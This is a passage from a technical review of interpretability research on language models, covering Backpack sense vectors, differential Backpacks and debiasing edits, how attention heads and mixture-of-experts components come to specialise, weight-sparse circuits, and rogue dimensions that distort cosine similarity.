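Hewitt and colleagues describe a sense as an aspect of a word's predictive use, which is different from a dictionary sense. A dictionary separates the interest that a bank charges from the interest that a lobby represents, but sense 3 of "interest" favours "rate", "rates" and "groups", which all often come right after "interest".

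Training does not assign roles to the sense numbers. One network computes all the sense vectors from the words' embeddings, and Hewitt and colleagues suggest that this may be why a number keeps its role from word to word. But the roles are only tendencies. For example, sense 10 of "science" has no obvious connection to gender and favours "settled" and "settle".

A list of top words is also a selective view, since every sense gives a score to the whole vocabulary. The researchers therefore tested the senses against human judgements. For each pair of words in four standard datasets, they took the cosine similarity of the two words' vectors for one sense and correlated the results with people's ratings. The last column gives the correlations for the word embeddings of GPT-J, a transformer with 6 billion parameters:

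| What people rated | Sense 12 | Sense 14 | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of words (SimLex-999) | 0.522 | 0.500 | 0.492 |
| Similarity of verbs (SimVerb-3500) | 0.471 | 0.502 | 0.374 |
| Relatedness (RG-65) | 0.754 | 0.591 | 0.766 |
| Relatedness (WordSim-353) | 0.749 | 0.655 | 0.673 |

Sense 12 is clearly better on relatedness, and sense 14 is slightly better on verbs. If sense 12 simply held more information about words, it would have come first on every test. The verb result also fits the role inferred from sense 14's top words, because verbs with similar meanings tend to take similar objects.

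Hewitt and colleagues trained smaller Backpacks with different numbers of senses per word. Perplexity fell from 38.6 with one sense to 29.3 with four, 26.0 with 16 and 24.1 with 64. Going from one sense to four added less than 2% to the number of parameters, so model size can't explain most of that drop. With a single sense, the output is one weighted average of one vector per word. Each additional sense has its own vectors and weights, so the model can combine one aspect of a recent word with a different aspect of an earlier one.

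### Turning down a gender stereotype

Because a sense pushes every prediction in the same direction, a researcher can edit it once and know how the edit will act in any sentence. Hewitt and colleagues tried this with sense 10 and 40 words for professions. They used prompts such as "My nurse said that" and measured

bias = average over prompts of the larger of *p*(he)/*p*(she) and *p*(she)/*p*(he)

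An unbiased model would score 1, and the unedited Backpack scored 4.34. Setting sense 10 of the profession to zero lowered the score to 2.88. Choosing the best amount to remove for each profession, using separate prompts, lowered it to 2.16. Hewitt and colleagues report these changes as reductions of 44% and 65%, which refer to the excess over 1:

(4.34 − 2.88) / (4.34 − 1) = 0.44

(4.34 − 2.16) / (4.34 − 1) = 0.65

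The ratio fell by 34% and 50%. A ratio of 2.16 is still a clear preference, so sense 10 accounts for much of the stereotype but not all of it. The rest must come from other senses or from the weights.

Removing the direction between "he" and "she" from the profession's embedding in an ordinary transformer lowered the transformer's score only from 7.02 to 6.72. Its later layers can still recover the stereotype from the rest of the embedding.

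"Backpack Language Models" (Hewitt et al.) also edits factual associations by replacing the part of each "MacBook" sense vector that predicts "Apple" with one that predicts "HP". After this edit, the model continued a sentence about the MacBook by describing HP's computing strategy. The paper gives only a few samples, which show that such an edit is possible but not how reliable it is.

### Weights below zero

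In the original Backpack, the weight that context gives a sense can be zero but never negative. Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Backpack Language Models*, argue that this limits the model. If "bank" appears in a financial report, the model can ignore a sense that predicts river words, but it can't use that sense to make those words less likely.

Their differential Backpack computes two sets of weights for each sense and subtracts one from the other:

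α = softmax₁ − *λ* × softmax₂

The first softmax excites senses and the second inhibits them. The model learns a separate *λ* for each sense, averaging about 0.85 in the main model. The logits are still a sum with one term for each sense of each word, so each contribution remains exact, but its sign can now change with the context.

Subtraction allows outputs that a weighted average cannot produce. Suppose each word has one sense, the context has two words with perpendicular unit vectors *u* and *v*, and the best output is 1.5*u* − 0.5*v*. If the weights are positive and sum to one, the output must lie on the line segment between *u* and *v*. The closest it can get to the best output is *u*, with a squared error of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Skianis and colleagues prove that the differential version can reach the best output exactly if *λ* is at least 1/3.

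An ordinary Backpack with more senses can avoid the restriction by learning a second sense vector that points the opposite way. When Skianis and colleagues trained both designs on an artificial task of this kind, the ordinary Backpack's error fell from 0.275 with one sense to 0.002 with 16, which eliminated its disadvantage. On real text, however, the relative gain from subtraction was larger with 16 senses (5.0%) than with four (3.8%) or 64 (3.4%). The geometric argument therefore can't be the full explanation, as the researchers acknowledge.

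For the main comparison, they trained models of about 70 million parameters on Wikipedia text. They also trained several versions of the Backpack that each had only part of the new mechanism:

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Backpack | 24.60 |
| Two sets of weights, added instead of subtracted | 24.30 |
| One set of weights, rescaled for each sense | 24.51 |
| Two sets of weights, with *λ* fixed at zero | 24.55 |
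| Signed weights from a different formula (Cog Attention) | 24.72 |
| Differential Backpack | 23.52 |
| Transformer | 21.09 |

The differential Backpack closed 31% of the gap between the ordinary Backpack and the transformer. Adding the two sets of weights gave only 28% of that improvement, so most of it depends on subtraction. Negative weights alone are not enough. Cog Attention takes the sign of each weight from the match between query and key and keeps the total size of the weights at one, and it did no better than the ordinary Backpack. Skianis and colleagues trained each control once. Three runs of the ordinary Backpack varied by about 0.12, so the small differences among the controls mean little, but the drop to 23.52 is far too large to be chance.

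The new weights helped only at the sense layer. Using the same subtraction inside an ordinary transformer barely changed its perplexity (21.00 against 21.09), and adding it to the transformer within the differential Backpack made that model worse than the ordinary Backpack. An attention head can already output a vector that cancels another, so it gains little from negative weights.

### The river sense of "bank"

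Skianis and colleagues chose two senses of "bank" in each model, one favouring financial words and the other river words. They compared the weights of these senses at the word "bank" in two contexts. In the differential Backpack, the financial sense's weight rose from 0.33 in a river context to 0.46 in a financial one, while the river sense's weight fell from −0.10 to −0.50.

To see the effect on a prediction, suppose that the river sense at a weight of 1 would add 4 to the logit of "shore" in both models (the 4 is invented, but the weights are from the experiment):

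| | River context | Financial context |
|---|---|---|
| Differential: weight of the river sense | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| Differential: effect on "shore" | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Ordinary: weight of the river sense | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary: effect on "shore" | +0.28 | +0.24 |

In the differential Backpack, moving from the river context to the financial one lowers the logit of "shore" by 1.6 through this sense alone. That makes "shore" about five times less likely relative to a word that the sense doesn't affect. In the ordinary Backpack, the logit changes by 0.04, which changes the relative probability by about 4%.

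In this example, the river sense has a negative weight even in the river context, so it slightly lowers the scores of the river words it is supposed to stand for. If the model predicts "shore" there, the support must come from other senses or other words. In the financial context, the ordinary Backpack may still be able to lower the scores of river words, because it raises the weight of its financial sense from 0.09 to 0.36, and a sense can have negative scores for river words.

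### Does inhibition choose between meanings?

Negative weights can cancel the wrong meanings of a word such as "bank", but this is one instance of a much more general mechanism. If it were their main purpose, they should matter most after words with many meanings. Skianis and colleagues tested this by setting all the negative weights in a trained model to zero, rescaling the rest, and grouping the rise in prediction error by the number of meanings that WordNet, a lexical database, lists for the preceding word. Error rose by 2.45 nats after words with one meaning, 2.24 nats after words with eight or more, and 3.0 to 3.3 nats after tokens such as punctuation and fragments of words.

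Negative weights account for 45% of the total weight in the main model. Every sense has positive weights in some contexts and negative ones in others, so there is no separate group of inhibitory senses. Removing the negative weights after training raised perplexity from 23.5 to 350, but a model trained without them ends up only about one point worse. The large increase overstates how much a Backpack needs inhibition, because the trained model had adapted its sense vectors to subtraction.

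In a second test, Skianis and colleagues took pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "bank", and tried to predict whether the word has the same meaning in both. They based the prediction on how similar the sense weights were between the two sentences, and did the same with several other representations. Accuracy was between 53% and 58% for all of them, compared with 50% for guessing, and the differential Backpack had no consistent advantage over the ordinary one. The hidden states of the underlying transformer did no better than 58%, so these models may be too small for the test to detect a difference. The negative weights alone reached 55.3% in a model with 170 million parameters, which suggests that they contain a little information about meaning.

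Some senses separate meanings more cleanly in the differential Backpack than in the ordinary one. The differential model has one sense of "rock" that favours "canyon" and another that favours "punk" and "gig", while the two most relevant senses in the ordinary model each mix geology with music. With 64 senses per word, 37 senses in the differential model had a correlation above 0.6 with human ratings of relatedness, compared with eight in the ordinary one. Skianis and colleagues point out that a word's senses are nearly perpendicular to one another, so they are not copies. But perpendicular senses can still encode the same relationships between words. If sense 2 of every word were sense 1 turned by 90 degrees, both senses would give the same ranking of word pairs by relatedness. The 37 senses may therefore overlap in what they encode about meaning, even if they favour different next words.

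### Removing a sense or reversing it

Negative weights also allow a stronger form of debiasing. For each of 20 professions, Skianis and colleagues found the sense that most affected the choice between "he" and "she" and made its weights negative. They measured bias as the average absolute difference between the log-probabilities of the two pronouns. A difference of 0 means no bias, and a difference of 1.92 means one pronoun is about seven times as likely as the other. They measured side effects as the KL divergence the edit caused among all other words.

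| Model | Bias before | Bias after | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 70 million parameters | 1.14 | 0.86 | 0.030 |
| Differential, 70 million | 1.77 | 1.47 | 0.095 |
| Ordinary, 170 million | 1.74 | 1.19 | 0.173 |
| Differential, 170 million | 1.92 | 1.16 | 0.056 |
| Ordinary, 350 million | 1.29 | 0.93 | 0.233 |
| Differential, 350 million | 1.49 | 1.01 | 0.042 |

The differential Backpack started with more bias than the ordinary Backpack at every size and ended with slightly less only at 170 million parameters. Its main advantage was in the two larger models, where the edit disturbed other words much less. This makes sense because an ordinary Backpack is never trained with negative weights. At 70 million parameters, the ordinary Backpack had the smaller side effects, and Skianis and colleagues can't explain the reversal. They trained one model of each kind for this test, so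 the pattern needs to be replicated.

### What the exact account costs

The differential Backpack still predicts text less well than a transformer of the same size. Skianis and colleagues tested whether this is because its senses must add up, by putting a small MLP after the sum. This lowered perplexity from 23.52 to 23.09, closing only 18% of the remaining gap, and made the contributions inexact. When the researchers removed single senses from the version with the MLP, the typical contribution was off by more than 40%. In the purely additive version, predicted and actual changes agreed to within rounding error.

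Most of the gap comes from lost depth. The sense vectors take up parameters, so the Backpack has eight layers, while the transformer of equal size has 14. A transformer with only eight layers had a perplexity of 23.38, almost the same as the differential Backpack's, with 19 million fewer parameters. The Backpack's extra parameters therefore gave it a readable interface without improving its predictions.

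The exact contributions are also concentrated enough that a short list of senses explains much of a typical prediction, though it leaves a noticeable part unexplained. At 300 positions in the text, the researchers removed the ten senses that contributed most to the correct next token, out of what could be thousands in a long context. The token's log-probability fell by 3.7 nats, compared with 0.01 when they removed ten random senses. When they kept only the top ten and removed everything else, it fell by 1.2 nats.

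Nobody has shown that any of this holds in a large model. The advantage of the differential Backpack over the ordinary one shrank from 4.4% at 70 million parameters to 2.5% at 350 million. At the larger size, an ordinary transformer still had a lower perplexity, 18.02 against 19.96. Hewitt and colleagues leave open whether Backpacks can keep up with transformers as both grow.

### Adding senses to an existing model

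Most good language models are ordinary transformers, so it would be convenient to get sense vectors from them without training a Backpack. In principle, a transformer already has something similar, because the output-value part of an attention head turns each word's embedding into a fixed vector.

Skianis and colleagues took such vectors from the heads of their 14-layer transformer. The best of its 112 heads had a correlation of 0.475 with human ratings on WordSim-353, compared with 0.731 for the best of 16 learned senses. The comparison puts the later heads at a disadvantage, because the method gives them raw embeddings, whereas they normally receive a stream that many layers have changed. This mismatch is also why the method fails to describe the model. Rebuilding the transformer's output from these vectors alone left a relative error of 0.85.

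Cruz and Aji (2026), in *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, first tried to convert a small open model, SmolLM2-360M, into a Backpack by further training. Its perplexity rose from 25.1 to between 196 and 357. Even when they froze the original network and trained only the sense vectors and their weights, perplexity rose to 237. They suspect that the senses could not replace the rich final vectors the model relies on. The 32 most important directions of those vectors account for only 85% of their variance, and reaching 95% takes 287 directions. They note that this does not prove conversion is impossible, because different words have different sense vectors.

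Their solution, ACROS, leaves the model's final vector *B* in place and adds a weighted sum of senses *M*:

*H* = *B* + *g* × *M*

The number *g* starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. Cruz and Aji then trained the senses, the weights and *g* on about 10 billion tokens. Perplexity stayed at 25.1, and the model recalled facts as well as before.

In this design, the senses no longer account for the whole prediction. By Cruz and Aji's measure, they contribute about 1.7% of it, and the rest comes from the original network. A researcher can still compute exactly what each sense adds, but the network's much larger contribution remains unexplained.

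Cruz and Aji tested whether the senses can identify a word's meaning in a sentence. They compared how strongly each of 32 senses was active for the word in the sentence and for the same word next to each WordNet definition, then chose the definition with the closest match. This method scored 64.95 out of 100, compared with 65.2 for always choosing WordNet's first definition and 79.0 for a system trained on labelled examples. The same method scored 63.75 with the original model's hidden states, so nearly all the information was already in them. With eight senses instead of 32, the score was 64.91. If the senses divided up a word's meanings, the number of senses should matter more.

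They also tried to steer the model towards suitable substitutes for a word, such as "cost" for "charge". Increasing one sense by 20% made the substitutes more likely in all 5,161 cases when they chose the sense using the known answers, in 90% when they used the model's own top predictions, and in about half when they chose at random. But the effects were tiny. In the best case, the combined probability of the substitutes rose by about 0.16% of its previous value.

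Changing the best single coordinate of the hidden state had 6.2 times as much effect, but 31 times the KL divergence from the original predictions. Cruz and Aji conclude that senses steer more precisely. For small changes, though, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so a push 6.2 times as strong should produce about 38 times the divergence. By that standard the coordinate was no less precise than the sense, only stronger. (The researchers could also choose from far more coordinates than senses.)

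The method worked on two other families of small models. A 1.7-billion-parameter version of SmolLM2 predicted text better, but its senses matched human ratings less closely and had weaker steering effects. Cruz and Aji think a better model benefits less from the added senses, so it learns to rely on them less during training.

### Senses across languages

If senses encode parts of meaning, a translation should activate a similar mixture of them. Cruz, Adelani and Aji (2026), in *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation*, used this idea to adapt English Backpacks to Estonian, Indonesian, Swahili and Turkish. Their method, SENSIA, averages the sense mixtures of all the words in a sentence into one vector. If *u*ᵢ is the vector of an English sentence and *v*ᵢ that of its translation, training reduces

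loss = −log [exp(*u*ᵢ · *v*ᵢ / *τ*) / sum over *j* of exp(*u*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ / *τ*)]

Here *j* runs over all the translations in the batch, and *τ* controls how strongly the loss penalises wrong translations that are close to the sentence. The loss is small when a sentence is much closer to its own translation than to the others. SENSIA applies the same loss in the other direction and to the transformer's final states. It also trains the model to predict text in the new language.

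After training, the nearest sentence in the other language was the right translation about 97% of the time for most languages. On ten tests of reasoning and reading, SENSIA scored on average 2.3 percentage points higher than a similar method that aligns only ordinary hidden states. Both methods scored low, and on one task with two options SENSIA got between 51% and 55%.

Whole sentences can match without their individual senses matching, so Cruz and colleagues took pairs of translated words and compared the pattern of similarities among each word's senses. The correlation between the patterns was 0.25 to 0.30, versus 0.16 to 0.21 after ordinary training on the new language. They conclude that the local arrangement of senses survives the change of language, but correlations this low suggest that much of it is lost.

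They also tested how far a prediction depends on combining senses. In Swahili, keeping only the strongest sense of each word raised the prediction error from 2.98 to 8.77 nats, and weighting all the senses equally raised it to 10.10. Guessing uniformly among all the tokens would give about 10.8. Part of the increase may arise because the model was never trained with such mixtures. Still, the model needs several sense vectors in the right proportions, whereas one dictionary sense is enough for a reader who wants the meaning of "bank".

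SENSIA did badly on Chinese, where the English tokenizer splits text into long sequences of fragments. Sun and Hewitt (2023), in *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models*, had avoided this problem by training a Chinese Backpack from scratch with one token per character. Their model was slightly worse at predicting text than a transformer without the extra sense parameters (perplexity 9.18 against 8.87).

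Some of its 16 senses again had recognisable roles. Sense 10 favours characters that complete words. For the character meaning "sky" or "day", it favours the one that completes the name of the city Tianjin. Sense 12 favours characters with related meanings, such as "early" and "night".

Most Chinese words have more than one character, so the model has to build their meanings from the senses of several tokens. Sun and Hewitt measured, for each sense, what share of the weight each character of a word received in different sentences. For four-character idioms, the shares stayed within 10% of their average in 85% of cases. The figure was 70% for ordinary compounds and 61% for loanwords, whose characters mostly represent sounds. The model can thus represent a word that has no vectors of its own by combining its characters' senses in fairly constant proportions.

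This makes debiasing harder, because a stereotype may belong to the whole word rather than to any one character. Sun and Hewitt removed sense 15 from one character of each profession's name. The bias ratio fell from 58.13 to 21.34 for "soldier" and from 23.62 to 9.47 for "police", but only from 4.69 to 3.65 for "teacher". Removing sense 15 from both characters worked less well than removing it from one. Reducing sense 3 instead helped with "police" but not with other words. Sun and Hewitt suggest that the model may have spread information about gender over several senses, perhaps because it was small and trained too little.

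## Why do components come to specialise?

A Backpack has separate sense vectors because its designers built them in, but designers don't assign functions to the attention heads of an ordinary transformer. All the heads in a layer have the same design, and swapping the matrices of two heads leaves the model's output unchanged. If two heads, or two neurons in an MLP block, started training with identical weights, they would receive the same gradient at every step and stay identical. Random initial weights make them differ, but only in small, accidental ways, and a theory of specialisation has to explain how these differences grow into distinct functions.

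### How similar heads come apart

Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, studied why heads specialise using a deliberately simple task. Each input is a sequence of random noise vectors, one of which also contains a signal, and the model has to output that vector. The signal is a mixture of a few fixed directions, in proportions that can change from one sequence to the next. Each head takes the dot product of a single vector *k* with every vector in the sequence, applies a softmax to get weights, and outputs the weighted average of the sequence. The model then averages the outputs of its heads.

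A small example shows why it helps for heads to differ. Suppose the signal points along a direction *u* in half the sequences and along −*u* in the other half. A head whose *k* points along *u* finds the right position in the first case. In the second, the right position gets a very low score, so the head picks a noise vector instead. If each head puts all its weight on one position, the error is the sum over positions of (correct weight − average weight)²:

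| Two heads | Error when signal is *u* | Error when signal is −*u* | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both along *u* | 0 | 1² + 1² = 2 | 1 |
| One along *u*, one along −*u* | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 | 0.5 |

The remaining error of 0.5 comes from whichever head points the wrong way. Its softmax weights must add up to one, so it always attends to something and adds noise to the output.

Such an arrangement takes a while to develop during training. In one of Sagitova and colleagues' simulations, the signal had a constant part and a part whose sign varied. Both heads had begun turning towards the constant part by time 1, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. They separated along the varying part only at about time 10.

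The delay depends on the size of the accidental differences. If the vectors have *D* coordinates, a random head's overlap with any given direction is about 1/√*D*, or 0.01 for the 10,000 coordinates in this simulation. The overlap then grows roughly exponentially, so the time it takes to reach a noticeable size is proportional to log *D*. On a plot, the heads seem to stay unchanged for a long time and then specialise suddenly.

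When several directions vary, the heads separate along them in order of variance, starting with the greatest. With two directions, four heads ended up with the four combinations of signs, so each head responded to both directions rather than just one. When Sagitova and colleagues replaced the standard softmax with one that normalises all the heads together, each head tended to learn a single direction. The data were the same, so a detail of the architecture determined whether each head learned one feature or a mixture.

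The model also helps explain why researchers can remove many heads from trained transformers with little loss of performance. With the shared normalisation and a fixed list of possible signals, the error stopped falling once there were as many heads as signals. An extra head has no new signal to learn, and the standard softmax does not let it switch off. The harm from redundant heads depends on the task. They add lasting noise in this model but are almost harmless in an earlier theory of how attention learns regression from examples in a prompt.

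The simplified model is far simpler than a real language model. It has one layer, its heads use the same query for every input, and each input has exactly one relevant position. Its heads copy what they find without transforming it, so the theory covers where a head reads but not what it writes. The theory also assumes an endless supply of new examples and plain gradient descent, whereas most developers use Adam. The order in which heads specialise may carry over to real models, but the timings probably won't.

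### The influence of the training data

In this theory, the variation in the data determines which directions the heads learn and in what order. Armstrong and colleagues argue that the data also determine whether a real model develops separable parts. They found neurons whose removal damaged the model's performance on one language, or on computer code, and on almost nothing else, but they found no comparable neurons for academic subjects. Their explanation is that Chinese and English share few tokens, so training on Chinese mostly changes weights that English doesn't depend on. Texts about biology and physics share most of their vocabulary and grammar, so training on them keeps changing the same weights.

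They measured modularity partly by counting the neurons that drew more than 60% of their activation from one kind of text. Between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons did, whereas none had drawn that much from one subject. They also zeroed the neurons for one kind of text, which did at least 37 times as much damage to that kind as to the others on average. For subjects, the ratio was at most 2.4.

A third measure, the overlap between the sets of neurons, is less informative. The sets for two languages shared less than 0.3% of their combined members, but the sets for two subjects also shared less than 2%. Since a neuron's shares of activation add up to one, it can rarely rank near the top for two categories, whether or not the model is modular.

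A probe could still identify a question's subject by adding up many weak clues. Suppose 10,000 independent neurons each differ between biology and physics by only 0.03 standard deviations. Their sum differs by 0.03 × √10,000 = 3 standard deviations, enough to classify 93% of questions correctly. Each neuron is still almost equally active on both subjects, so one could not impair the model on biology alone by removing a small set of them.

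Armstrong and colleagues say in their paper's subtitle that the granularity of training data "determines" modularity, but they didn't train any models. They inferred the cause from tests on three already trained models, using text sorted in two ways. They also measured damage differently in the two tests, using the error in predicting every token of a text for languages and accuracy on multiple-choice questions for subjects.

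Armstrong and colleagues also claim that the exact content of the training data shapes what a group of neurons does, but the evidence for this is weaker. Compared with zeroing random neurons, zeroing the Chinese neurons lowered accuracy on mathematical word problems by an extra 10 points in a Llama model and 1.3 points in a Qwen model, with no extra drop in Mistral 7B. They attribute this to how much Chinese mathematics was presumably in each model's training data, but one would expect Qwen, which comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, to have had the most. With only 150 problems, a gap of 10 points is also only about two standard errors.

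A direct test would be to train two models on the same biology and physics texts, but give one of them a separate set of tokens for each subject. If the explanation is right, only the model with separate tokens should develop biology neurons.

### Forcing most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) intervened in training by changing the weights rather than the data. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code and, after every step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept until, in the sparsest models, about one in 1,000 was left. They also kept only about one activation in four.

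When most of a model's weights must be zero, a neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so spreading a feature over many coordinates uses up the limited connections. This limit also distinguishes the stream's native axes from other directions, because rotating the stream would make the zero weights nonzero.

To test whether jobs became easier to separate, Gao and colleagues used 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they mean-ablated everything else. The circuits in sparse models had about 16 times fewer connections than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Part of this gap comes from the counting method. If ten neurons in an ordinary model each read from the same ten coordinates, all 100 connections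 are counted, even if few of them matter.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP block responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines whether the model writes a double or single mark.

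Even in this circuit, the components are not fully dedicated to one job. The two neurons and the parts of the attention head they feed have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 32 of which do something else or nothing. Only some of the circuit's components kept the same meaning across all the training data. In harder tasks, Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread over several components that also did other work, though less so than in ordinary models.

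A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined individual weights. It found that a substantial fraction of the weights remaining in a sparse model had a recognisable role of their own, which was not true of an ordinary model.

The separation reduces capability. When Gao and colleagues kept the total number of weights fixed and set more of them to zero, the circuits shrank but the model predicted code less well. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so it does not favour this trade-off unless someone imposes it.

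### What do experts specialise in?

Many large models use a kind of sparsity that takes less compute. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. The router scores each expert by the dot product of the token's vector with a learned vector for that expert, and only the highest-scoring experts run. OLMoE-1B-7B, an open research model, uses 8 of 64 experts in each layer, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b uses 4 of 32.

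Developers adopted the mixture-of-experts design to save computation. *The Illusion of Specialization* tested three models on exam questions from nine fields and found that the same few experts dominated in every field, although the name suggests that one expert handles medicine and another handles law. For each field, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) listed the experts with the highest average routing weight. They compared two fields by dividing the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one. The average score was 0.87. For comparison, two lists of eight experts that share seven would score 0.78.

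But they normally recorded the routing only at the last token of the prompt. Armstrong and colleagues had found in a pilot experiment that, with multiple-choice prompts, the vectors at that position clustered by the answer letter the model was about to give, not by the content of the question. Some of the agreement between fields may therefore come from the shared task of choosing a letter.

Other evidence against experts for broad topics doesn't have this weakness. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, found that experts received tokens from each source in a large text collection roughly in proportion to the source's size.

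Which experts process a word depends on its context as well as the word itself. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, gave gpt-oss-20b the word "apple" in an everyday sentence and in computer code. In the first layer, the router chose mostly the same experts in both contexts, but the overlap shrank in later layers. They attribute this to the router only taking dot products, so similar vectors must go to similar experts, and a token's vector depends more on its context in later layers. Very different vectors can also go to the same expert, so we can't tell what each expert does just from how the residual stream is organised.

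In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) propose that experts specialise in narrow tasks. They collected the passages in which an expert made its largest contributions to the stream and had a language model describe what the expert did. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another adds endings to chemical names. A second language model then used the descriptions to distinguish passages where the expert was active from passages where it wasn't. The second model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.8 for most experts.

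They also wrote new sentences to fit the descriptions of 30 experts. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. When they used sentences meant for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time. This control is weaker than it looks, because a router that picks 8 of 64 experts leaves each one out 87.5% of the time on average.

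Herbst and colleagues' statistical argument that experts perform narrow tasks is also flawed. They grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far each expert's output departed from its layer's average. In late layers, the departure was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they take as a sign of fine-grained specialisation. But merging clusters can only hide differences, so finer groupings tend to give higher scores whatever the experts do. Their comparison with simulated random experts corrects for small samples but not for this effect.

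Lasy and colleagues reached a different conclusion, that each expert has a bundle of unrelated jobs. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose a given expert, then sorted the descriptions of all the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with one coherent topic should have all 20 features in one cluster. If the features were a random selection, they would fall into

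50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) = 16.6 clusters

on average. The true figures were 10.8 for OLMoE and 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b. One expert responded to "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and also to "spices and herbs".

Requiring a topic to fit in a single cluster is a strict standard, because a broad subject such as medicine could easily span several of the 50 clusters. Even so, the result places experts closer to a random selection than to a single theme, though they are more coherent than chance.

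The two accounts conflict less than they seem to from their scores, because their tests used different proportions of positive passages. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative passages, so always answering "yes" gives an F1 score of 0.67. Lasy and colleagues made only 15% of the passages positive, roughly the share of tokens an expert receives, which lowers that score to 0.26. In their test, a version of Herbst and colleagues' method scored 0.31 on OLMoE, while descriptions based on many separate features scored 0.60.

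The choice of passages also matters. Herbst and colleagues selected those where an expert contributed most strongly, and the earlier work on BERT showed that readers easily find a single theme in extreme examples. An expert may do one recognisable thing when its output is largest and many other things on the rest of its tokens.

The same caution applies to reports of experts for particular languages. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) counts an expert as exclusive to a language if that language accounts for more than a chosen share of the expert's use. Such an expert could still have many other functions on text that the comparison left out.

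### Interference and capacity

Lasy and colleagues suggest that a model may put C++ and spices in the same expert because sharing a component saves capacity and does harm only when two of its functions are needed at once. Suppose medical text makes up 2% of all tokens, and two medical features each occur independently on half of it. Each then occurs on 1% of all tokens, and the two coincide on 0.5%. Two unrelated features, each also occurring on 1% of tokens, would coincide on only 0.01%, 50 times less often. A model with more features than experts can therefore reduce interference by grouping largely unrelated features, and superposition depends on the same arithmetic.

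Related jobs can use the same computation. The 28 neurons in Llama that add numbers also help answer questions about months and hours, and using separate neurons for each task would waste capacity. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens by what they mean or by the processing they need. If experts group them by processing, some groups that look arbitrary may have a common function.

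Training methods can also produce mixed experts. Developers usually add a penalty that makes the router use all the experts about equally, because otherwise it would send nearly all the text to a few of them. If the penalty applies within a small batch of text that covers only a few topics, the router has to spread each topic over all the experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick report that Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that balancing within small batches, instead of across large ones, removed the differences in expert use between topics. This is good evidence that training choices affect specialisation, because the study compares models trained in different ways.

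If components share jobs because the model lacks capacity, adding capacity should make them more specialised. Gao and colleagues found this when they made their sparse models wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same. The circuits got smaller and the predictions improved.

Herbst and colleagues report a similar pattern for the neurons inside experts. They tested how well a single neuron could identify each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech. Neurons in experts did better than neurons in ordinary MLP blocks, and the advantage was largest in models that use a small fraction of their experts at a time. But the researchers took the best result for each concept from any expert in any layer. OLMoE has 1,024 experts to choose from, while an ordinary model has one MLP block per layer. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent it. If 90% of those tokens were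 examples of the concept, a neuron that always answered "yes" would score 0.95.

Specialisation by language is harder to explain by interference. Chinese and English rarely occur in the same passage, so they should be able to share neurons with little interference, yet Armstrong and colleagues found neurons that serve almost only one of them. These neurons are a small minority, since about 99% of neurons fell below the 60% threshold. Sharing may also cause problems during training that the calculation leaves out. If one neuron serves both languages, an update that improves it for Chinese can make it worse for English, even if the two never appear in the same text.

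## When does averaging over components hide what single ones capture?

Armstrong and colleagues found that a small minority of neurons favour one language or computer code, and an average over all neurons would barely reflect them. A pooled score can also mislead when a few components outweigh all the others. But selecting single components introduces its own errors, and some information can be recovered only from several components together.

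### A few coordinates that outweigh the rest

Suppose a representation has 768 coordinates. In 767 of them, the values for two words are unrelated, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The last coordinate is 100 for every word. In the numerator of the cosine, the 767 products are negative about as often as positive and nearly cancel. In the denominator, the squares add about 767 to each squared length:

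cos ≈ (100 × 100) / (100² + 767) = 10,000 / 10,767 = 0.93

Two unrelated words therefore look almost identical. If the large coordinate never changes, the cosine still ranks pairs correctly, but over a much narrower range. Two words whose other coordinates have a correlation of 0.5 have a cosine of 0.96, and two identical words have a cosine of 1. The problem is worse if the large coordinate is 100 for some words and −100 for others. The cosine of two unrelated words is then about 0.93 if that coordinate has the same sign in both, and about −0.93 if it does not.

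Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that a few coordinates can supply almost all of the average cosine similarity between token representations. They took 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia and split the average cosine into one contribution from each of the 768 coordinates, for GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT) and XLNet. In layer 11 of XLNet, a single coordinate supplied 99.6% of an average cosine of 0.98. In XLNet's final layer, the largest coordinate averaged 180, while the others had a standard deviation of 0.77. In GPT-2's final layer, three coordinates supplied 97% of the average cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel call such coordinates "rogue dimensions".

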